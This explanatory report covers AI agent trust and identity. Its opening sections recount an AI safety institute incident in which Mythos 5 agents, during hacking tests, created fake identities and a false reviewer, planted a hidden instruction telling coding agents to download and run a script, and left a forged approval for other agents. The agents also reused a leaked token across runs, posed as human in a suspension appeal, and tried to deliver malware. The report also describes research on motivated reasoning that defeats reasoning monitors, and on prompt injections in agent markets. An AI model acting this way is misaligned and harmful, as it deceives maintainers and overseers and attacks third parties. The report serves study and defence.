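Some of the false signals were meant for machines. On another of the maintainer's projects, the agent posted a bug report containing an instruction that people would not see on the page but a coding agent would see when it fetched the report's text. According to Gooding, the agent addressed Claude Code, Codex and Cursor by name and told them to download and run a script. This was a prompt injection aimed at whichever agent the developer might use to sort bug reports. Demir found it while looking into the pull request.

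The agent also left a message that seemed to come from a bot and stated that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged. Willison says the message was left for the next AI agent to read. An agent that trusted it would have believed in a review that never happened. It could have avoided this by checking the pull request's review status on GitHub, which an ordinary comment cannot change. On the ADK repository, though, even that status could have shown a genuine automated approval.

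### Accounts that passed from run to run

UK AISI ran the agents in separate virtual machines, but they could all reach the same public websites. One Mythos 5 agent put a GitHub token in a public post. Gooding reports that agents in other runs found the token and took control of the account, and that agents left one another instructions in a shared repository. AISI describes one agent that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and told them how to reuse its accounts.

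Once the token was public, its use no longer showed which agent was acting. Someone who saw only the GitHub account would have attributed several agents' work to a single user. AISI could tell the agents apart because it had its own record of every run, 212,840 messages in total.

The agents that followed the notes also took a risk, because anyone who found the token could have written under the account's name. An outsider could have planted instructions that looked like advice from a fellow agent. Running agents on separate machines does not isolate them if they can all read and write in the same public place.

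GitHub eventually suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human. In the most serious run, after people challenged its pull request, the agent considered continuing under a new identity, so a suspension might not have deterred it.

### What stopped the attempt

The maintainer closed the pull request after confirming that it contained malware. AISI's security team separately noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The team ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

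UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. In another run, for example, an agent's code ran in at least 53 isolated containers belonging to GitHub's automatic update service, according to Gooding. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The false reviewer failed because Demir and the maintainer examined the code, and a busier project might have had nobody to do that.

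### How much the set-up contributed

AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. The agents had a hacking task, hacking tools and open internet access, and nobody had told them which uses of it were forbidden. No monitor could block their actions as they happened. The public cannot buy these models in this configuration, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. It observed only a few events and does not know how likely similar events would be elsewhere.

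AISI mistakenly gave some agents on the newer, more difficult range the prompt for the older one. Gooding explains that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the intended way in was out of bounds under that prompt. The agents therefore had grounds to think that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI considers the wrong prompt only part of the explanation, because in some runs an agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed.

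Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Those conditions explain how the agent could reach a real maintainer, but they don't by themselves explain why it invented a reviewer. The task may explain more, because deceiving people is a common hacking technique. An agent told to break into a network is therefore closer to being told to deceive than one told to fix a bug. AISI is right that nobody asked for the deception, but the case is weak evidence about agents that do ordinary office work.

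### Whether the model took its targets for real people

In August, AISI could not say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent's reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes to the test environment. This matters because inventing a reviewer is fraud only if it is done to fool a real person rather than a simulated character in an exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October follow-up, tested what the model would have done with better information. A long-running agent periodically condenses its work into a summary, then continues from it. In the incident, these summaries described real people as "personas", so the agent repeatedly read its own mistake as an established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the malicious pull request, made its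 wording neutral, and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued the task for up to 50 turns while another model simulated all the tool results. In separate trials, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. Preparing an attack without launching it counted as continuing. When the summary also contained a section with an explicit order not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials, though any failure to follow that order is worrying.

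Most of the other models in this experiment also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. The model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human developers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. Another reason was that machines in the test network had looked up the maintainer's email provider, but many other people use that provider.

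Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. This is some evidence of motive, but the maintainer was in fact real, so most bad arguments would be expected to conclude that the maintainer was simulated anyway. A matching test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model's errors favour the convenient answer or just "simulated". Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as relatively indirect, because they don't have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

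Whatever the cause, such reasoning weakens monitors that look for trouble in a model's written reasoning, which the model itself produces. In a separate incident that Anthropic analysed, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor would work better if it also checked the model's actions, for example by looking for two accounts that agree with each other and were opened by the same agent.

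### Other models in simulated tests

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. They recorded how far each model went towards attacking an outsider's software. The stages included creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and, finally, trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
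|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The last column understates how often models faked an identity. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, but it usually ran out of room for text before the test ended and might otherwise have gone further.

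When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up after failing to get an email address and a GitHub account. This fits signalling theory, since anything that makes accounts harder to open also makes a reviewer harder to fake. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

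The figures for newer models are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in 2% of runs. AISI therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

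Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, on the day of the disclosure, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

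AISI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other while they worked, and both have a stake in the result because AISI ran the test and Anthropic developed the model. In August, AISI announced that it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, review the incident. In October, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for that review.

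## Credentials, reviews and reputations in markets of agents

The maintainer in AISI's incident could settle the matter by examining the code, but an agent that orders dinner for its user can't taste the food first. It has to rely on what the restaurant claims and what other customers report.

### False advertising in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and contractors. The small version of the market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted up to three specific items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and got no value from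 an order that lacked any of these.

The researchers then let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. One version listed awards and certifications that the business did not have. Another claimed thousands of satisfied customers and quoted made-up reviews. A third warned of food poisoning at competitors. Two more versions were prompt injections, and the stronger one imitated an emergency alert about the competition.

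The researchers counted how many payments the dishonest business received, out of three. None of the tactics had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although the fake emergency brought in 1.6 payments on average from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse. With these models, the dishonest business often received all the payments when it used prompt injections. False awards and popularity claims worked too, especially on the two smaller models.

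Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking is out of date. The design also limits what the test can show about any model, because no business had a genuine award. An agent that ignored every credential would have done perfectly, but it would serve its user badly in a market where some credentials are real.

Even a genuine credential helps only if the agent compares offers. In a separate test, every model favoured the business that made the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, so under those conditions a business gains more from answering quickly than from offering better quality.

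### A deposit behind each claim

In Microsoft's market, nothing carried over from one purchase to the next, so a false claim could not hurt a business later. Newer simulations carry history between trades. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a lasting market where agents trade on behalf of private individuals, with public ratings and optional inspection of the goods. It tracks six types of safety failure across five models.

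Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, measured the effect of ratings alone and the added effect of a deposit. GPT-4o, by then an old model, ran both the buyers and the sellers. Each seller chose the true quality of its goods and the quality it advertised, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed prices so that a seller earned 4 on a high-quality item advertised honestly and 6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality.

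With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented an average of 45.8 of the 357 items sold per run, or about 13%. In the other version of the market, a seller could back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. Misrepresented sales fell to 14.0 out of 462, or about 3%, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled.

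The deposit on a high-quality claim was 8, so a successful challenge turned the seller's profit of 6 into a loss of 2. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a false claim earns 6 − 8*p* on average. Honestly selling high quality is more profitable once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the set-up, and each version was run only five times. In further runs, where sellers could exchange messages and faced financial pressure, there were only 7 to 10 misrepresented sales per run with ratings alone. During a simulated price war, the deposit reduced the number only from 9.8 to 8.0, which could easily be chance.

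Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. With ratings alone, every seller planned to cheat towards the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. These are stated intentions, and the questions may have suggested some of them. But human sellers behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

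### A public registry and its reviewers

ERC-8004 is a standard meant to give agents a reputation that no single company controls. It uses three registries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. One registry records agents' identities, another collects feedback about them, and the third is for independent checks of their work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. The third registry was not yet running on the main networks when they did the study.

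| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records without proof of payment or a linked task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
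| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the rule applies only to the owner's registered accounts. Anyone can open another account, called a wallet, and review the agent from there. Security researchers use the term "Sybil accounts" for accounts that one party creates to look like many people.

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent that currency to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged groups of reviewers whose money led back to the same source. Roughly 8% of all the feedback came from reviewers they did not flag.

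A shared source of money does not prove that one person controls the wallets, since a currency exchange, for example, may send the first funds to thousands of unrelated customers. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like a script than like separate customers. The flagged reviews did not always inflate scores. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged reviews lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

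The missing proof of payment is also ambiguous, because the standard makes such proof optional and some agents may work for free. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments separately on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent anyone a payment of the kind agents commonly use.

Faking a review is cheap. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one more top rating to raise its average above 90, which cost about a quarter of a cent to submit on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of the rating. The registry also accepts numbers on any scale, including revenue in dollars, so one extreme entry can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in a plain average.

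The standard warns that Sybil accounts can distort the plain average, which was not intended as a measure of trust. Users are meant to choose which reviewers to count, but this requires systems for rating reviewers, which do not exist yet. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting the influence of reviewers funded from the same source, and tying each review to a payment or task. These measures would make faking harder, although a payment alone would not show that the buyer and the seller are different people.

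### How bad vendors could drive out good ones

If buyers cannot identify good agents, good agents may stop being worth building. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) bases this argument on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets such as used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't.

MCP and A2A let an agent list a skill but have no standard field for how often the agent succeeds at it. An unreliable vendor can post the same description as a reliable one, so buyers can't tell them apart and will pay both a price that reflects average quality.

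Suppose half the vendors succeed 92% of the time and the rest 55%, the two rates in Mittal's simulation. Buyers who can't tell them apart expect 73.5% from everyone. A vendor that spends money to raise its success rate from 55% to 92% gets the same price, so it is better off saving the money. As more vendors skip the investment, the average success rate and the price both fall. Reliable vendors with better opportunities elsewhere leave, which lowers the average further, until only the 55% vendors remain.

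This can happen without any vendor lying, because a language model can overestimate its own ability and return a fluent wrong answer, a failure that Mittal calls "confident-wrong". These errors also accumulate when agents delegate to one another. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and fail independently, the final result is right only 61% of the time.

Mittal's remedy is a "Trust Layer" on top of the existing protocols, with three parts:

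- **Descriptors** state an agent's success rate, the test behind that figure, the version of the agent tested and an expiry date.
- **Screening** gives the agent a task with a known answer, or relies on a signed test result from a third party that others can reproduce.
- **Reputation** records the outcomes of real jobs, and old evidence expires when the vendor changes the underlying model.

A third party's test helps only if it resembles the buyer's task. Xie (2026) similarly concludes in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* that verification can restore trade between agents negotiating prices only if it covers the point in dispute.

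Mittal proves that the layer can separate reliable vendors from unreliable ones if its credentials meet the cost condition that the trial job in the earlier example met before the answers leaked.

Mittal proposed the Trust Layer before anyone had built it, and the paper contains no measurements of a real system. Its simulation doesn't query a language model and assumes each vendor's success rate. In the simulation, reliability falls to 55% without the layer and stays near 92% with it, but this only illustrates the proof. Mittal also accepts that the layer may fail where nobody can check the work or where vendors can discard their identities.

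The predicted collapse also depends on buyers learning nothing from earlier purchases. Many orchestrators could keep their own records of which agents did good work, which would give vendors that want repeat business a reason to be reliable.

Evidence from a human market suggests that unverified claims can survive where sellers have a reputation to lose. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) analysed 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards, whose value depends on their condition. Sellers graded the card's condition themselves, for free, in 33% of listings and paid an independent company to grade it in 4%. Sellers with strong reputations graded their own cards more often and could charge more for cards they had graded. Independent grading was more common for expensive cards and among sellers with weaker reputations.

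Kido and Ohtsubo explain the pattern by treating reputation as collateral. The gain from a false claim grows with the card's price, but the damage to the seller's reputation does not, so a given reputation can back claims only up to a certain price. The data are observational but fit this explanation well.

### When a reputation is worth keeping

Collateral is useful only if an agent that cheats loses it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon its identity and start again. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money its customers have entrusted to it. After cheating, it usually has to restart with a new identity that attracts little business.

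In this model, a good reputation both discourages and encourages theft. It brings the agent more business, which means more future fees to lose but also more money to steal.

Suppose an established agent handles 100 per period, earns a fee of 6 and could take 70 by cheating. Each period of delay reduces the value of future income by 10%. Honest work is then worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on, which adds up to 60. Cheating is more profitable because it yields 70 immediately. If the reduction were only 5%, honest work would be worth 120 and the reputation would be worth keeping, unless the agent could quickly earn the difference under a new identity.

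The main condition generalises this comparison. Let *θ* be the share of the entrusted money that the agent can take, *f* its fee as a share of that money, and *β* the value today of 1 earned in the next period. A better reputation makes cheating less tempting if *θ* is less than *f*/(1 − *β*), and more tempting if *θ* is greater. In the second case, the most trusted agents become the most dangerous. In the example, the threshold is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, which is below the agent's *θ* of 0.7.

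The condition holds when reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit. It determines how the temptation to cheat changes as a reputation grows. Whether cheating is profitable at a particular moment also depends on the cost of re-entering under a new identity and on what that identity can earn.

Gatta and colleagues assume that an agent rebuilds its reputation gradually, by doing good work. The ERC-8004 data suggest that this may not hold in open registries, where a new agent can get a high average rating for less than a cent. If buyers relied on that average, a cheat would lose very little by starting over as a new agent. Xiong and colleagues did not measure how much buyers rely on it.

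### Deposits and honest newcomers

A deposit, or stake, gives a cheat something to lose even if identities are free. If the agent in the example has to deposit 20 and forfeits it by cheating, cheating yields 50 instead of 70. Honest work also becomes less valuable, because the agent could have invested the deposit elsewhere. At a return of 3% per period, the deposit costs it 0.6 out of every fee of 6, so honest work is worth 54 instead of 60. That is still more than cheating yields, so the deposit deters cheating, but it costs the honest agent a tenth of its income.

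Gatta and colleagues find another drawback. A larger deposit makes additional business less profitable, so honest agents have less reason to put effort into their work. They conclude that a market should set the deposit no higher than needed to prevent cheating. Lei and colleagues' simulation leaves out these drawbacks. Its honest sellers always got their deposits back, lost no other income while the deposits were held and never lost a challenge by mistake.

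The form of the requirement matters most to newcomers. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the deposit is proportional to the business an agent handles, so a new agent with few customers deposits little. A fixed fee takes a larger share of the income from a small job. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, a certificate is worth buying only if the seller's goods are above a certain price, so an honest newcomer selling something cheap has no reputation and no good reason to buy a certificate.

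Deposits for reviewers, one of the options Xiong and colleagues suggest, are harder to justify than deposits for vendors. A vendor gets business in return for its deposit, while an honest reviewer usually gets nothing. Even a small deposit could drive away honest reviewers before it deters vendors who profit from fake reviews.

Any deposit scheme also needs somebody to decide which claims are false. In the market studied in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), the platform never sees a product's true attributes, so it must set penalties without knowing which claims the merchants' agents invented.

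Another option is to limit what an agent can steal. ERC-8183, a related standard that Gatta and colleagues describe, holds the customer's payment until an evaluator accepts the work. If this reduced the amount the agent in the example could steal from 70 to 50, honest work would be worth more than cheating, even without a deposit. The newcomer would need no capital for a deposit, but it would have to wait for payment and rely on the evaluator's judgement.

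## Proving who an agent is and for whom it acts

A deposit or a good reputation deters cheating only if buyers can tell which agent it belongs to. When an agent spends its user's money, the payment service also needs evidence that the user agreed. Engineers can build on existing standards for both purposes, many of them older than today's AI agents.

### Who published a card

A signature on an A2A agent card covers an exact sequence of bytes, so it would become invalid if another program wrote the same card with different spacing or field order. The signer therefore converts the card to a standard form before signing it, and the client does the same before checking the signature. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature also identifies the key and gives the address of a key set where the client can fetch it.

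A signature proves very little if the client accepts any key set the card points to. An impostor can copy a card, sign it with a new key, and point to a key set that contains that key, and the signature will verify. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* recommends a policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, and what to do when a key is revoked. For example, a client could accept only key sets on the vendor's domain. The signature would then show that someone with a key from that domain approved the card.

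Agents can't use a signed card to prove their own identity, though, because anyone can download it and present it.

### Which program is connecting

Bearer tokens have a similar weakness, because a server accepts them from anyone who has them. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, gives each program a name and a certificate that ties the name to a key pair. The certificates expire quickly, and software such as SPIRE replaces them automatically. In mutual TLS, both sides of a connection present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys.

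A server can also tie a token to one program's key. The token then works only if the sender proves it holds the key, through mutual TLS or DPoP, a standard in which the sender signs a proof. On Moltbook, this would have made the copied tokens useless to anyone who lacked the agents' private keys.

A workload identity check shows which program is connecting. A hijacked agent still passes because its name and key haven't changed. Harm scores in TrustFork were higher with attested model names, which suggests that showing the result of the check to an orchestrator's model can also backfire.

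### Who vouches for the agent

A SPIFFE name means little to a company that has no reason to trust its issuer. In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, from a research unit of the telecoms company Orange, propose adding decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials.

A decentralised identifier is a globally unique name that the agent's operator manages. It comes with a document listing the agent's public keys, so the agent can prove the identifier is its own by using the matching private key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the agent from an issuer, for example that a licensed payment company operates it. The agent stores the credential and presents it to a recipient, who checks the issuer's signature and whether the credential has expired or the issuer has revoked it.

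How much a credential proves depends on how selective its issuer is, because a mimic can easily get one from an issuer that signs whatever an applicant writes.

### On whose behalf it acts

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can support either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it names only the user, so the receiving service cannot tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, one field names the user and another, called "act", names the agent. If that agent delegates to a subagent, the "act" field names the subagent, and the first agent moves to a field nested inside it.

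This is the kind of delegation token that the privileged workflow on Google's repository lacked.

The nested names are weaker evidence than they look. According to an early draft of a proposed extension, hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, a standards body), earlier actors in the chain are for information only. Token exchange doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path across several exchanges. The newer version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), proposes six formats. Three declare the path and three make it verifiable, and the formats differ in how much of the path the recipient can see.

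*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent these relationships or to state an actor's type. Both documents are drafts, so if a company adopts them now, its partners' software may not be able to read the result.

### One payment, step by step

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) combines several of these methods in a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools. The broker must keep an agent within the authority it received, even if an attacker controls everything the agent's model writes.

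Suppose a user asks the planner to hire a driver to the airport for at most $80. The planner finds a firm that charges $62 and leaves the payment to a subagent. Under Dantuluri and Sundi's design, the payment could go as follows.

| Step | What the broker checks | What the broker issues | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User authorises planner | The user's login and the planner's certificate | A signed token that names the user and works only for the planner | Pay one driver up to $80 today |
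| Planner delegates to subagent | That the planner holds the first token and the new limits are no wider | A new signed token that records the path and works only for the subagent | Pay the chosen firm $62 within five minutes |
| Subagent requests payment | The token's signature, expiry and revocation status, the subagent's certificate, the payee and the amount | Permission for this call, with an entry in a tamper-evident log | Make the payment |

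Suppose that text on a web page hijacks the subagent and tells it to send $500 to another account. The broker refuses because the payee and the amount are both outside the token's limits. No model takes part in that decision, so persuasive wording can't change it. An attacker who copies the token can't use it without also presenting the subagent's certificate. But a real payment system would also have to count payments, or the subagent could pay the firm $62 repeatedly until the token expired.

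A hijacked planner can do more damage by choosing a fake driving firm that the attacker owns and paying it $80. Every signature is valid and the payment is within the user's limits. The broker has protected the rest of the user's money but not the $80. The user could prevent this loss by approving the firm first, but that would mean another interruption.

As with agent cards, valid signatures show who holds the keys but not whether an agent is honest, competent or free from an attacker's influence. This also limits Dantuluri and Sundi's claim that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, because the broker can stop only attacks that exceed the token's limits. The payment to the fake firm stays within those limits.

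### Eight requirements and the gaps in existing systems

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from their standard and rate nine existing standards against them. The table lists the existing standards they think can meet each requirement directly. OpenID Connect is a login standard built on OAuth. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them.

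| Requirement | Standards that can meet it |
|---|---|
| Every step traces back to a person's permission | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Delegation can only narrow permission | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A token works only for the program that received it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
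| Revocation promptly reaches every point that checks tokens | None |
| A tamper-evident log traces every privileged action | None |
| Software outside the model decides what to allow | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

Several standards partly meet the two requirements marked "None". Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement the most important, because a hijacked model that controls access will let the attacker in.

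They then examined three frameworks that developers use to build agents, running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the requirements by default. None claims to be an authorisation system, so developers have to add one.

MCP's July 2026 rules did better, at least as written. Each token names the server it is for, which stops another server from reusing it, but the rules don't narrow permissions at each delegation. The ratings are rough, and the paper's two assessments of MCP disagree on changing keys, revocation and logging.

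In practice, servers can fall well short of the rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers for OAuth flaws and found at least one in each.

### How the broker performed

Dantuluri and Sundi tried four attacks on the broker: misusing an agent's authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a subagent. The broker blocked all four, which had succeeded against a baseline system that gave every agent the same broad bearer token and let the model decide what to do with it. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a token's restrictions, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

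In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked subagent could take all 8,100 possible actions in the baseline system and an average of 1.5 with the broker. These numbers follow mostly from the set-up, because the baseline token allowed everything and 1.5 is the average size of the subagent's task. The result is a useful check that the code enforces its limits, but it doesn't estimate how much damage the broker would prevent in a real company.

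One test gave the attacker the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token, and the attack worked. The protection against token theft therefore depends on how hard it is to steal or fake that identity.

Each permission check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop and each token exchange about 5.4, while a model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond. Contacting a separate broker over a network would take much longer than the check itself, though probably still less time than the model's response.

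The tests did not include a live model. A live model couldn't make the broker ignore a token's limits, but testing with one would show how often tight limits prevent an honest agent from finishing its job. Somebody also has to turn a request such as "hire a driver" into a list of allowed payees and amounts. If the planner's model writes that list for the subagent, a hijacked planner can make the list as broad as the planner's own token allows.

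Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a security product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. The broker creates and checks tokens with a single secret. This is fast, but any other company that could check a token could also forge one. Companies that don't fully trust one another would need public-key signatures or a broker they all accept.

### Messages that pass through other agents

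Mutual TLS protects a message only between two directly connected agents. If the planner's order reaches the payment subagent through a third agent, that agent can read the order and change it before passing it on. Budzyn and colleagues therefore have the sender sign the message itself and put it in an envelope that stays intact in transit. They use CBOR, a compact binary format, because an agent that reads a JSON message and writes it out again may change its bytes and invalidate the signature.

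The design has three main layers. Decentralised identifiers and task-specific credentials establish what each agent is allowed to do, mutual TLS protects each connection, and the signed envelope protects the message as it travels over several connections.

An agent can also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that hidden data obeys a rule without revealing the data. A planner could prove that a payment is below the user's limit without disclosing the amount to an intermediary. But Budzyn and colleagues point out that a made-up or malicious result also gets a valid proof if it fits the rule. For example, a $62 payment to a fake driver would pass because it is below the limit.

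The study describes itself as "primarily theoretical" and did not measure overhead, leaving tests of signed envelopes to future work. It does give signature sizes. Large quantum computers could break the signatures in common use today. ML-DSA, a replacement designed to resist them, needs 2,420 to 4,627 bytes per signature, against 64 for a common current type. The larger size matters most for drones and small devices on slow connections. Envelopes also grow as each agent adds its own proof.

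The microsecond timings from Dantuluri and Sundi can't fill this gap, because their broker uses no public-key signatures and sends no envelopes.

### NIST's advice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours building on standards that companies already have. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff blog post of 27 August 2026, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It advises against giving agents a user's password or a long-lived token. Tokens should expire quickly, work for one service and allow only what the task requires.

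The post also warns against relying too much on human approval. People who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, and attackers already exploit this by flooding people with login prompts. In the payment example, asking the user to approve each driver would limit the damage from a hijacked planner only if the user read the request.

A company can assign identities to its own agents, but an online shop doesn't control its customers' agents, so identifying them is harder. If a customer and an agent share a password, the shop may not be able to tell them apart. According to NIST, work on tying agents' credentials to users' identities is still at an early stage.

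These recommendations are not binding. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they are for government agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series on agents, came out on 27 October.

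NIST is also planning a demonstration project. To inform it, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) asked companies how they use agents and what worries them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). For now, the project does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). Its results may therefore help a company manage its own subagents sooner than they help a planner use subagents from a stranger.

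### Revocation, privacy and control of the registry

Better cryptography would not solve some of the remaining problems. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) attributes many of the risks to failures in how organisations manage trust, such as unsigned descriptions and weak revocation.

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen credential, but they don't cut the thief off immediately. If a certificate lasts five minutes and nobody checks a revocation list, a thief may have up to five minutes left after the owner reports the theft. In the design by Budzyn and colleagues, an agent whose identity has been revoked cannot renew its certificate. To cut it off sooner, its partners have to check a shared registry whenever it connects. The registry is a ledger that several computers maintain, so a revoked agent may still get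 through before they agree on the revocation.

A broker that checks every call can act faster, but then no agent can work while the broker is down. Neither approach reverses a payment that has already gone through.

Budzyn and colleagues would also revoke an agent's credentials automatically if its trust score fell below a minimum. The score depends partly on how quickly the agent responds, so an attacker might be able to get an honest agent's credentials revoked by flooding it with requests. It would be sensible to add a human review or an appeal.

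Identity checks can also reveal more than a transaction requires. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, vendors can combine their records of what its user buys, and a complete delegation path can expose a company's internal structure. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for A2A, would let an agent disclose selected parts of a signed card. The driver's firm could then learn that the planner is authorized to pay $62 without learning who else is in the delegation path. Investigators may need the full path if something goes wrong, so somebody has to keep it and decide who can see it.

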